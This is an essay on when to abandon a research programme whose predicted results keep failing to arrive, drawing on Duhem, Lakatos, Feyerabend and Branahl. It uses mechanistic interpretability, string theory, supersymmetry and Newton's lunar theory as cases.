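# When to give up on a research programme whose promised results keep failing to arrive

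## What does it mean for a research programme to fall behind its promises?

A research programme is a series of theories or methods that scientists develop over years around the same central assumptions. In Newtonian astronomy, for example, astronomers spent two centuries revising their figures for the masses, positions and speeds of the planets while keeping Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The term's present meaning comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who worked in London. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that, in his account, a programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of supporting assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

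Some research programmes succeed after missing their predictions or deadlines for decades, but others never do. The people who work on a programme or fund it have to decide whether to continue before anyone knows if it will succeed. Researchers now face that choice in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it.

Philosophers judge whole programmes as well as single theories so that they can tell a revision from a wholesale rejection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, made this distinction possible by working with a unit that could survive small changes of theory. For example, an astronomer who adds a planet to the solar system revises Newtonian astronomy, while one who drops the law of gravitation abandons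 it.

### Duhem's problem

To predict where Mars will appear tonight, an astronomer has to combine Newton's laws with the masses, positions and speeds of the Sun and planets, and with some assumptions about the telescope. If Mars turns up somewhere else, at least one of these is false, but the observation does not show which. More generally, if a central assumption H and supporting assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O fails to occur, it follows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem, who set it out early in the twentieth century.

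The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street goes to look and sees none. The belief may be wrong, but the person may instead be on a different street or mistaken about what brick looks like.

Duhem's favourite case was a test of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which transparent materials attract and repel. With some further assumptions, this theory implied that the index of refraction (the measure of how sharply light bends when it passes from one material into another) equals the projectile's speed in the new material divided by its speed in the old one. The index for light entering water from air is about 1.33, so light should travel about a third faster in water. The rival wave theory implied that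 light travels more slowly in water. François Arago proposed a measurement, Léon Foucault found a workable way to make it, and light turned out to be slower in water. Arago thought this conclusively refuted the projectile hypothesis. Duhem disagreed in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He argued that Foucault had shown only that the propositions behind the speed ratio could not all be true, and that the mistake might lie in what Newton's followers had assumed about the forces on the projectiles. Duhem believed physicists could have built a projectile theory that fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

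Physicists stopped defending the projectile theory of light after Foucault's experiment, and Duhem thought them right. Among them was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the theory for years with one correction after another. Logic did not force him to stop, but Duhem thought he would have lacked "good sense" had he gone on. Good sense is not a very usable standard, as Duhem knew. He wrote that it is vague, that it does not reach everyone at the same time, and that vanity makes physicists indulgent towards their own systems.

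Good sense is also a poor guide in a pair of cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they likewise supposed that there was a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. There was no Vulcan, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Duhem's appeal to good sense offers little help. A sensible astronomer would have made the same assumption both times. Astronomers eventually told the two cases apart by testing that assumption directly, which they could do by pointing a telescope at the place where the planet ought to be.

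### Three kinds of shortfall

"It has not delivered" can mean several things, and the evidence that would settle the complaint depends on which of them is meant.

An anomaly is an observation that contradicts a programme's prediction. The standard example is Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's laws and the known planets could not explain. Earlier, for some sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory had yielded only half the observed motion of the Moon's orbit. With anomalies, the useful evidence comes from checking the supporting assumptions separately, as astronomers did when they searched for Vulcan. Each time an assumption that could plausibly be at fault passes its own check and the discrepancy stays the same size, the error becomes more likely to lie in the hard core.

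An overdue result is one that a programme's members expect but nobody has yet obtained. Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody detected it until 1838. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an apparent refutation that astronomers were right to live with, but it is at least as much an overdue result. The shift is smaller for more distant stars, and the idea of a moving Earth does not specify how far away the stars are, so failing to detect a shift ruled out nearby stars but not a moving Earth. Failure to find something counts against a programme only to the extent that its members had reason to expect success by then with the instruments they had. It also matters whether they had committed to a date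 or to the size of the effect, because a programme whose members never do so cannot be late and deserves no credit for that.

The remaining kind is a tool that arrives but does less than its makers promised. Suppose engineers build a scanner to detect a disease, and it works, but a cheap blood test catches just as many cases. Nothing is late, and nobody has made a false prediction about nature. The scanner falls short when compared with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the task, which a new method must beat. Losing to a baseline is strong evidence about a tool's usefulness for that task but weak evidence about the assumptions behind it. The physics behind the scanner may be correct even if the scanner is not worth buying, and a useful tool can rest on a mistaken theory.

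People who defend or attack a programme often switch from one complaint to another. "Give it time" is a fair reply to someone who says that a result is late, provided that the methods for getting it are improving, but it is a much weaker reply to someone who has just shown that the blood test works as well.

### Believing, working and giving up

Scientists may have good reason to doubt a programme and still be right to keep working on it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, reports that the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it in 1977. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true", for example when doctors decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. Pursuing a theory means working on it, and scientists often pursue theories that are less believable than their rivals.

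Whether a theory is worth working on is a different question from whether it is probably true, as the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers shows. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark study from 1954 suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nonetheless began to work on the idea that bacteria cause many ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were rational from the start, although the evidence then favoured the acid theory, because a theory can be promising without being probable, for instance by being easy to test. The example needs a little caution, since everyone who tells it knows how it ended, but the distinction does not depend on a theory's later success. Whitt (2023),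 in *Theory Pursuit*, describes numerous nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but declined to accept it. A scientist can also accept the mainstream view while working on a marginal one, as Godfrey-Smith (2020) notes in his lecture slides on Laudan.

"Giving up" is as ambiguous as "falling behind", because people can abandon a programme's methods, its assumptions or its aim. In the study of light, for example, Arago's original procedure for comparing the speeds of light was unworkable, so Foucault changed the method and kept the question. Biot later gave up the assumption that light consists of projectiles. Neither gave up the aim of explaining how light behaves. People do sometimes abandon an aim, as engineers did with the perpetual-motion machine.

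Giving up an assumption takes more evidence than giving up a method, and giving up an aim takes more still. Researchers can drop a method once they know that another does the job better or that this one cannot do it. An assumption usually supports several methods, so the failure of one is only weak evidence against it. The case against the assumption becomes serious when methods that share it but otherwise differ all fail. To abandon an aim, researchers need some reason to think that no available method could achieve it, or that achieving it would no longer be worth the time and money. The perpetual-motion machine is an unusually clear case because the conservation of energy rules it out. Laudan's own unit, the research tradition, combines general assumptions about a subject with views about the right methods for studying it, so a critic who rejects "the tradition" may be rejecting either.

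### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units called neurons, which engineers arrange in layers. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers, using connection strengths called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Developers design this procedure but not the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers do have data from which to build an explanation, because they can record the network's internal activity, meaning the value of every neuron, while it processes a sentence or an image.

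In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), a team led by Chris Olah at the AI company OpenAI proposed a way to read the internal activity of neural networks. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* lists the essay's three claims and calls them speculative. The first is that networks represent the world in features, which correspond to directions in the space of internal activity. A feature might stand for a curve, a breed of dog or a legal term. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out steps of the computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features more strictly, as units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, though they admit the notion remains "central yet elusive". If the field has a hard core,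 it is probably close to the first two claims.

Neural networks are harder to explain because many neurons don't stand for a single feature. One neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping combinations of neurons. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of superposition that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then approximates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

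A model can represent five features with only two neurons by arranging the features like evenly spaced spokes on a wheel. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the model's readings are 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and negative for the other two. An offset of −0.31 removes the false readings and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are active together, they partly cancel, both fall below the cut-off, and the model's output shows feature 2, which lies between them and isn't active. The compression works as long as few features are active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network could in principle represent a very large number of features with little interference.

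A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Given the values of, say, 1,000 neurons, it might choose among 16,000 candidate features, switch on a few dozen, and rebuild the original values from those alone. In a common version, training minimises

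‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where a is the original activity, â is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of candidate feature i, and λ sets how heavily active features count against the result. A small λ gives a faithful copy with many active features. A large one gives a short list and a worse copy. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each candidate and try to say what it stands for. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, or to the way the first network uses its own activity. That a short list will also be the right list is a supporting assumption.

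Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer neural networks completely or almost completely. Bereska and Gavves speak of specifying a network's whole computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* states the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work". Researchers hope such an explanation would let them notice dangerous reasoning before a system acts on it and predict behaviour in untested situations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the goal to an extremely precise MRI scan of a model. These statements differ in how much they promise. In an essay on their long-term hopes in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers called nearly everything they wrote "almost definitionally extremely speculative", so it would be unfair to treat it as a firm prediction.

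Duhem wrote that a physicist is like a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from the state of the whole body, and unlike a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Interpretability researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, but unlike the watchmaker, they still have to find the useful parts. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: split the network into components, describe what each one does, and test the descriptions. They write that when a test fails, either the split or the description needs improvement.

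Suppose a researcher labels an SAE feature "legal language", switches it off, and finds that the network writes contracts as well as before. The label may be wrong, or the SAE may have split the network's activity into the wrong features, in which case a different method could still succeed. Or the network may not store this kind of information in directions, and then every method that looks for directions will have trouble with it. The researcher could stop seeking a complete explanation and use the SAE wherever it beats a baseline, which is roughly what supporters of pragmatic interpretability recommend.

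## How did Lakatos separate progressive from degenerating programmes, and can his standard say when to stop?

Duhem trusted physicists' good sense to decide when to stop repairing a theory. Lakatos wanted a standard that anyone could apply to a programme's record, and he worked it out in disagreement with the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn.

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can name in advance an observation that would refute it, and that they should reject the theory if someone makes that observation. In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) replied that scientists seldom behave like this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. Kaufmann's experiments contradicted Einstein's relativity in the year it appeared. A strict follower of Popper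 would have had to reject both theories. Popper's followers liked to ask Marxists what event would make them give up Marxism. Lakatos distrusted this question, and thought some Newtonians would have been equally unable to answer it about Newton's theory.

Kuhn had a more realistic picture of research. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he wrote that scientists usually take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles, such as what an unknown chemical sample contains. If a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist, not the theory. They start to doubt the theory only after gross failures, or after the most brilliant people in the field have failed repeatedly. Kuhn called the framework that scientists share a paradigm. He named some values that guide them when they choose a new one, such as accuracy and simplicity,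 but gave no rule for weighing these values. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos complained that Kuhn "seems now to fall back on irrationalism". If a change of paradigm is like a religious conversion, nobody can say that scientists changed their minds too early or too late.

### How a programme makes progress

Lakatos judged whole series of theories that share a hard core but differ in their protective belts. His negative heuristic is the rule that a programme's members change the belt and leave the core alone.

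The positive heuristic is the programme's plan of work, a partly spelled-out set of suggestions for changing the supporting assumptions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks how the atmosphere bends the planet's light, then perhaps looks for an unseen body nearby. The plan also gives scientists work before anything goes wrong. Newton's laws imply that a planet moves in an exact ellipse only if the other planets do not pull on it. They do, so Newton had to calculate these disturbances whether or not anyone had reported a problem with the ellipses. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, concluded that scientists may list their anomalies and put them aside while the plan keeps supplying good problems. They need to worry about the anomalies once the plan begins to run out of such problems.

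A new version of a theory makes theoretical progress if it predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor any rival programme predicts. It makes empirical progress if some of these predictions turn out to be true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it makes both kinds of progress and degenerating otherwise, though he asked for confirmed predictions only "intermittently". By this standard, predicting Neptune was both kinds of progress, but predicting Vulcan was only theoretical progress because nobody ever found the planet.

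A programme can therefore progress even though every theory in the series is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos also tolerated contradictions for a time. He thought Niels Bohr was right to continue with his model of the atom although its central assumptions contradicted one another.

Lakatos objected to three kinds of patch. The worst kind lets a theory escape refutation without predicting anything new. A better kind makes a new prediction, but no observation confirms it. He also counted a programme as degenerating if its members found new facts by patching the theory without a plan that led them there. His example was Max Planck's first correction to a formula for the radiation of hot bodies. This rule is harsh, since scientists still learn something new when a patched theory makes a correct prediction. Lakatos reasoned that scientists without a plan have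 no particular reason to expect the next patch to work.

A programme can fall behind because its rival succeeds, even if it makes no new mistakes. When the rival keeps predicting new facts, the programme must account for them afterwards, and Lakatos defined a programme as degenerating if it only explains what its rival has discovered.

### Halley's comet and Marxism

Lakatos's favourite example of success was Halley's comet. In the 1680s many people took comets for warnings from an angry God, while Johannes Kepler had proposed, in a little-known theory, that they travel in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in long ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley worked out from a short stretch of one comet's path that it would return more than seventy years later, and it did, after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos told his listeners that Halley had calculated the time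 "to the minute", which is a great exaggeration, since Halley gave only a rough date. But even a rough date was a bold prediction, because a comet travelling in a straight line would never return.

Lakatos used Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. These predictions were all false. Marxists then explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and also found explanations for the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956. Lakatos objected that every explanation came after the event and none led to a correct new prediction.

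Lakatos was not neutral about Marxism. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before he turned against the regime and fled in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he wanted a criterion that would class Soviet Marxism as unscientific. His charge against Marxism may still be right, but his two examples differ so much that almost any standard would separate them. Most people deciding whether to leave a programme face one with a few modest successes and many disappointments. Lakatos said that a few stunning predictions are enough to "tilt the balance", but he never said how few, or how long a programme may go without one.

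Lakatos had a separate test for programmes that make hardly any predictions about nature. He called such a programme degenerating when its members solve only problems that they themselves created while working on the original one. He seems to have devised this test before his other one, while criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap set out to show how facts can make a scientific theory probable. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He and his followers solved many of these problems, so the programme seemed to them to be making progress. Lakatos accepted a change of subject if the new problem was more important. The test suits people who develop tools and methods, and a critic can apply it by asking how many of the problems they have solved would matter to anyone outside the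 programme.

### When does a known fact count as a prediction?

At first Lakatos gave a theory credit only for predicting facts that nobody already knew. By this rule, general relativity got no credit for explaining the shift in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the shift for decades. This was an odd result, since most physicists thought the explanation was a great success.

His colleague Elie Zahar proposed an amendment, which Lakatos accepted in their joint paper on Copernicus. Under it, a fact is novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and either it was unknown or the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it. Curve fitting shows why this is reasonable. If a student draws a curve through five known points, the curve did not predict them. But if it also passes through a sixth point that she did not use, it deserves some credit, even if that point was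 measured years earlier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some readers may find the amendment suspiciously ad hoc, but calls it an improvement. It also makes the standard harder to apply. A judge can check whether a fact was unknown in 1915 by looking at what astronomers had published by then. To learn what a theory was designed to do, the judge has to reconstruct its author's purposes, and scientists who want credit for an old fact have a motive to remember those purposes conveniently. Even Zahar's own example is not entirely clear-cut, because Einstein had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since at least 1907. Zahar can answer that Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit the number, and whether a theory was adjusted that way is probably the right question. A programme's members should get credit for a known result if they could have got it wrong, which they could not if they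 chose their assumptions to produce it.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher and a close friend of Lakatos, thought that Lakatos's care had produced a standard with no force. He dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist", a joke that summarised an argument he had been making since the late 1960s.

If scientists must leave a programme once it degenerates, and funders must stop paying for it, they need a time limit, because every programme has poor years. But any limit would have ended some programmes that later recovered. For centuries, astronomers rejected the ancient idea that the Earth moves, until Copernicus revived it. Feyerabend could therefore respond to any limit by asking why scientists and funders should not "wait a bit longer". Lakatos had criticised Popper's rule for rejecting good theories too early, and a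 rule that ends programmes during a bad period has the same fault. If a young programme deserves patience because it may improve, so does an old one that may recover.

If the standard instead only describes how a programme is doing and obliges nobody to leave, a scientist who ignores it has done nothing wrong, however bad the programme's record. Feyerabend's official position was that "anything goes" is the only rule of method that would not exclude some of the best science. If Lakatos's standard permits every choice, it amounts to the same rule in more respectable language. *For and Against Method*, Motterlini's edition of the two men's letters and lectures, opens with an invented dialogue that paraphrases their published arguments. In it, Feyerabend compares the standard to a law under which a thief may steal as much as he likes and the police will praise him as an honest man, provided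 he admits to it.

Lakatos replied that a philosopher can say which programme is ahead today, but not which one a scientist should work on, because the position may change. "One can be 'wise' only after the event," he wrote. He required only that the members of a degenerating programme admit its failures, including the predictions that went wrong and the lack of new ones, and that the scores of the rival sides be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Members who accept this may rationally keep trying to make the programme progressive.

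He did not always keep to this position. The same book promises rules for the "elimination" of whole programmes. Motterlini, citing a 1971 paper, also attributes to him the view that editors should refuse to publish people who persist with a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Feyerabend noticed that scientists who may continue but can neither publish nor pay their assistants are not free to choose. Lakatos planned a full answer to *Against Method* but died in 1974 without writing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his letters contain cheerful threats but no sign of a developed answer, and that the problem is still open.

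Lakatos's reply is better than Feyerabend allowed, although it does not give Lakatos what he first wanted. The comparison with the thief is unfair because stealing is wrong even when the thief admits to it, and working on a programme that is unlikely to succeed is not wrong. Hiding the odds from people who fund the work or plan to build a career on it could be wrong, and a duty to publish failures forbids that. The duty also has practical effects without anyone ordering a scientist to stop, because a funder or doctoral student who reads an honest record can choose a different programme.

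A programme's past results are a guide to its future only if programmes that have been progressing are more likely to keep progressing. Lakatos admitted that he needed this assumption and could not prove it, but some advice follows from it. In Motterlini's dialogue, which draws here on Lakatos's student John Worrall, Lakatos suggests that the scientific community give most, but not all, of its money and effort to the progressing programme. This avoids much of the dilemma, because a small group can keep the weaker programme alive so that it can still recover, while its poor record reduces its support. Feyerabend's argument works best against a single decision that everyone must obey, which a scientific community rarely has to make. But an individual scientist does have to choose, as does a funder whose budget covers only one project, and the advice about dividing resources gives them little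 help.

Motterlini's Lakatos also claims that in the history of physics, nobody who stuck to a highly degenerating programme when a progressive alternative was available has ever reversed the situation. If true, this is a strong reason to leave such a programme, but it is difficult to check. He excludes atomism, the best-known comeback, because he considers it a general metaphysical idea rather than a specific programme. Historians also know how each programme turned out when they decide which ones were highly degenerating, so they may be reluctant to apply the phrase to one that recovered.

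His advice about shares also assumes there is a rival to fund. In the radio talk Lakatos said that there is "no refutation without a better theory", which suggests that scientists should keep even a poor programme until something better arrives. Yet he plainly thought people could give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism's future to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he wanted people always to wait for a replacement. That would be a strange demand, since a scientist can always say "we don't know" and work on something else.

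### The verdict on IQ research

In 1974 Peter Urbach, one of Lakatos's chief disciples, applied the standard to an ongoing dispute about why groups of people differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. Environmentalists explained the differences by the groups' circumstances, while hereditarians explained them by inherited endowment. Urbach argued in a paper that the environmentalist programme was degenerating in comparison with the hereditarian one. Lakatos encouraged the paper and took an active part in it.

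In 1987 James Flynn reported massive gains in IQ scores from one generation to the next across fourteen nations, a rise psychologists now call the Flynn effect. Inheritance could not explain the difference, because the people with the higher scores were the children and grandchildren of those with the lower ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the Flynn effect put the environmentalists in the lead, and it calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's methodology.

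Flynn's finding proves that something other than genes can produce large differences in average scores. It does not by itself identify the cause of every other difference, such as one between two groups living at the same time. It is also unclear whether the environmentalists had made a novel prediction, because their core claim, that circumstances cause the differences, is compatible with rising scores but does not imply them. The finding more clearly damaged the hereditarian programme, because its members now faced a large difference of the type they claimed to explain, and inheritance had not caused it.

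Lakatos could fairly say that he had always allowed for comebacks, but his advice to editors and foundations is much harder to defend. If they had acted on Urbach's verdict, environmentalist researchers would have lost their journals and grants thirteen years before the evidence turned in their favour. In a passage that appears in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, he also names three bodies of work that might fail a universal standard of good science: medieval science, environmentalist theories of intelligence and the elementary particle physics of his own day. But particle physicists went on to confirm the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and forces, in one experiment after another, up to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

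### Programmes that nobody can test

Urbach compared two programmes whose members could collect data. In some fields, the theory keeps developing while nobody can do the experiment that would decide whether it is right. Such a programme is degenerating by Lakatos's definitions because none of its predictions have been confirmed, but none have failed either. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) proposes calling it stagnant, meaning that nobody can judge it for now because no results are coming in, not that it lies halfway between progressive and degenerating. A programme must meet four criteria to qualify.

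1. Its members accept that they have gone too long without a confirmed prediction for the gap to be a normal pause. Branahl gives no number of years, because the normal gap differs between disciplines.
2. No rival programme is making progress on the same problem. He relaxes this to allow for several stalled rivals, as long as the same obstacle holds them all up.
3. The obstacle is an outside limit, such as an experiment beyond anyone's technical or financial means. A programme does not qualify if its trouble comes from false predictions, bad methods or a problem that was never a real one, or if its members have simply finished the job.
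4. The discipline still considers the problem worth a lot of effort. Branahl's signs of this include continued funding, many young researchers and the importance of the question.

A programme is stagnant in this sense only when it lacks experiments. If scientists have plenty of data that their theory doesn't explain, Branahl says, the theory is failing and they should change or discard it. By this rule, neural network researchers could seldom call their field stagnant, because they are rarely short of experiments.

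Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. String theorists describe particles as tiny vibrating strings, and hope to unite quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity. The effects that would directly test the idea appear at the Planck scale, an energy of about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of particle energy), while today's accelerators reach roughly 10⁴ GeV. Branahl writes that there are not even widely accepted ideas for an experiment.

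String theory meets three of the criteria fairly easily. Physicists have waited decades for a test, the limit on experiments is real, and uniting general relativity with quantum theory is one of the great problems of physics. It meets the requirement about rivals only in the relaxed form. Other physicists work on loop quantum gravity, in which space and time come in smallest units, but they face the same limit and have no experimental evidence either. The most important fact in string theory's favour is that string theorists did not choose the obstacle. It comes from the Planck scale, which follows from the strength of gravity, the speed of light and Planck's constant, and physicists knew all three long before anyone proposed strings.

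Supersymmetry, the idea that every known type of particle has a heavier partner that nobody has yet seen, is a harder case. Many physicists expected to find these partners at the Large Hadron Collider, because fairly light ones would have explained why the Higgs boson has such a low mass. Experiments have since ruled out many versions of the theory. Branahl counts the versions within reach of today's accelerators as degenerating. He reserves "stagnant" for theories about particles in the "desert", the range of energies between 10⁴ GeV and the roughly 10¹⁵ GeV at which physicists think three of the basic forces may become one. The accelerator that European physicists want to build next might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. Even a very generous estimate for a newer technology gives 10⁷ GeV, which would cover three of the desert's eleven factors of ten.

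Branahl also questions whether the problems themselves are real. Physicists invented many theories in this area because they found certain numbers in the Standard Model unnaturally small. But a number can be small for no reason, and then nothing needs explaining. He concedes that the field may have to get rid of such pseudo-problems before anyone can call it stagnant.

### Is it evidence that nobody has found an alternative?

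The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that physicists may have grounds to trust string theory without experimental evidence. One is the no-alternatives argument, which holds that if many capable people have looked for another solution to a problem and found none, that is some evidence that few solutions exist, and hence that the known one is right.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose physicists think a problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many. They give the known theory a 50% chance of being right if there are few and a 5% chance if there are many, so its overall chance starts at 27.5%. They then search for alternatives and find none. If such a search would fail 80% of the time when there are few solutions and 20% of the time when there are many, the chance that there are few rises from 50% to 80%, and the theory's chance rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%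 = 41%.

The whole gain comes from the gap between 80% and 20%. If the mathematics is very hard, or if nearly all the jobs go to people who work on the known theory, a search might fail 80% of the time in either case. Then the failure is not evidence either way, and the theory stays at 27.5%. Branahl reports that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder treats the shortage of alternatives in particle physics as a fault of the field, and thinks that physicists rely too much on beauty when they choose theories. Deciding between her view and Dawid's view of the same shortage would require knowing how hard people have tried to develop alternatives.

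Another objection is that astronomers before 1915 had no satisfactory alternative to Newton's theory, despite more than two centuries of work by very good mathematicians, and the theory was still wrong. A defender of Dawid can reply that one counterexample does not refute an argument that only raises a probability. Supporters of string theory must also argue that loop quantum gravity is not a serious alternative. Branahl finds such arguments too controversial to replace confirmed predictions. He reads Dawid as no longer demanding those predictions, and offers "stagnant" as a more modest position, in which physicists wait and claim no progress in the meantime.

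### Can "stagnant" become an excuse?

Branahl's criteria are too weak to stop scientists from keeping a failing programme alive by calling it stagnant, though he believes his sharp line between stagnant and degenerating programmes prevents this. A programme's own members largely decide whether the wait has become too long, whether any rival is serious and whether the problem is still important. Funding and large numbers of young researchers show that a programme is popular, and a degenerating programme can be popular for a long time.

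Branahl's new category therefore depends almost entirely on the outside limit, and supersymmetry shows how a programme's members can exploit that limit. When an experiment fails to find the partner particles, theorists can suppose that the particles are heavier. If they make them heavy enough, no accelerator can reach them, and the failing programme can no longer be tested. The limit on accelerators is real, but the theorists moved their prediction beyond it. Lakatos's older standard identifies this problem better than Branahl's category does, because the change rescues the theory without making any testable prediction.

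A fair judge should therefore check when the programme's members first said that the decisive test was out of reach. String theorists can point to a limit that existed from the start. Supporters of supersymmetry who expected to see the particles at CERN, and began to speak of a desert (a wide range of energies with no new particles) only after none appeared, should count the missing particles as a failed prediction. Those who had always placed the particles at higher energies can honestly say that their programme has only stagnated, but they cannot take credit for the excitement about lighter ones.

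Branahl also uses the term "stagnant" inconsistently. He defines a stagnant programme as one that nobody can evaluate, but later says that the diagnosis assures its researchers of "a sound and inherently promising methodology". If no evidence is available, the researchers have no more reason to be confident than to despair, and they may have been wrong from the start.

He is more careful about money. The next European accelerator would cost about 20 billion dollars, and he suggests that funders might "watch and wait" until the field shows some sign of movement. Scientists who accept the label on those terms would be given some patience but not the accelerator, which should make the label less attractive as an excuse. The advice is awkward for a field that is short of experiments, because it may not be able to move until someone pays for one. But here the new accelerator would cover only one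 of the eleven factors of ten, so physicists whose particles could lie anywhere in the desert have little reason to promise that it will find them.

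## Why did astronomers keep Newton's theory when it gave half the Moon's observed motion?

Lakatos and Kuhn both cited the Moon's motion when they defended scientists who keep a theory that disagrees with observation. Newton's theory of gravitation conflicted with the Moon's observed motion from the time he published it in the *Principia* in 1687, and nobody resolved the discrepancy until 1749.

The Moon's path round the Earth is slightly oval. Its nearest point to the Earth is the perigee, its farthest is the apogee, and the two together are the apsides. The line through the apsides turns about 3 degrees a month in the direction of the Moon's motion, completing a circuit in a little under nine years. Calculations from Newton's theory gave about 1.5 degrees a month, or eighteen years for a circuit.

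The failure was serious because Newton used the apsides to measure how gravity weakens with distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* gives his formula. If an orbit is nearly circular and the force varies as the nth power of the distance, then

n = (180/θ)² − 3

where θ is the angle in degrees that the body travels between its farthest and nearest points. If the apsides stay still, θ is 180 and n is −2, which is the inverse-square law. A turn of 3 degrees a month makes θ equal to 181.5 and n equal to −(2 + 4/243). The total force on the Moon therefore weakens slightly faster than the inverse square of the distance.

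Newton blamed the Sun for the extra 4/243. The Sun pulls unequally on the Earth and the Moon, and over a month the difference slightly loosens the Earth's hold. The clergyman Murdocke, in *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke*, restated Newton's rule for the effect in 1750. If an outside force removes a fraction c of the Earth's pull, the apsides advance each month by

360° × (1 − √((1 − 4c)/(1 − c)))

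Murdocke's figures for the Sun make c about 1/357 on average, and the formula then gives 1.5 degrees, half of the 3 degrees Newton needed. When Newton argued in Book 3 that the Sun accounts for the whole discrepancy, he used a solar force twice as large as the one he gives later in the same book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have made such loose ends hard for all but the most skilled readers to see. He did admit the gap in Book 1, where he noted in one short sentence after the calculation that the Moon's apsides move about twice as fast.

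### Newton's later attempts

Newton tried several times to find the missing half. According to Wilson's *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion* (2010), Newton attempted a derivation, probably in 1686, that combined the effects of an ordinary elliptical orbit and a circular orbit that the Sun had squeezed into an oval. Wilson calls the procedure "bold but unjustifiable", and Newton seems to have thought so too, because he dropped it.

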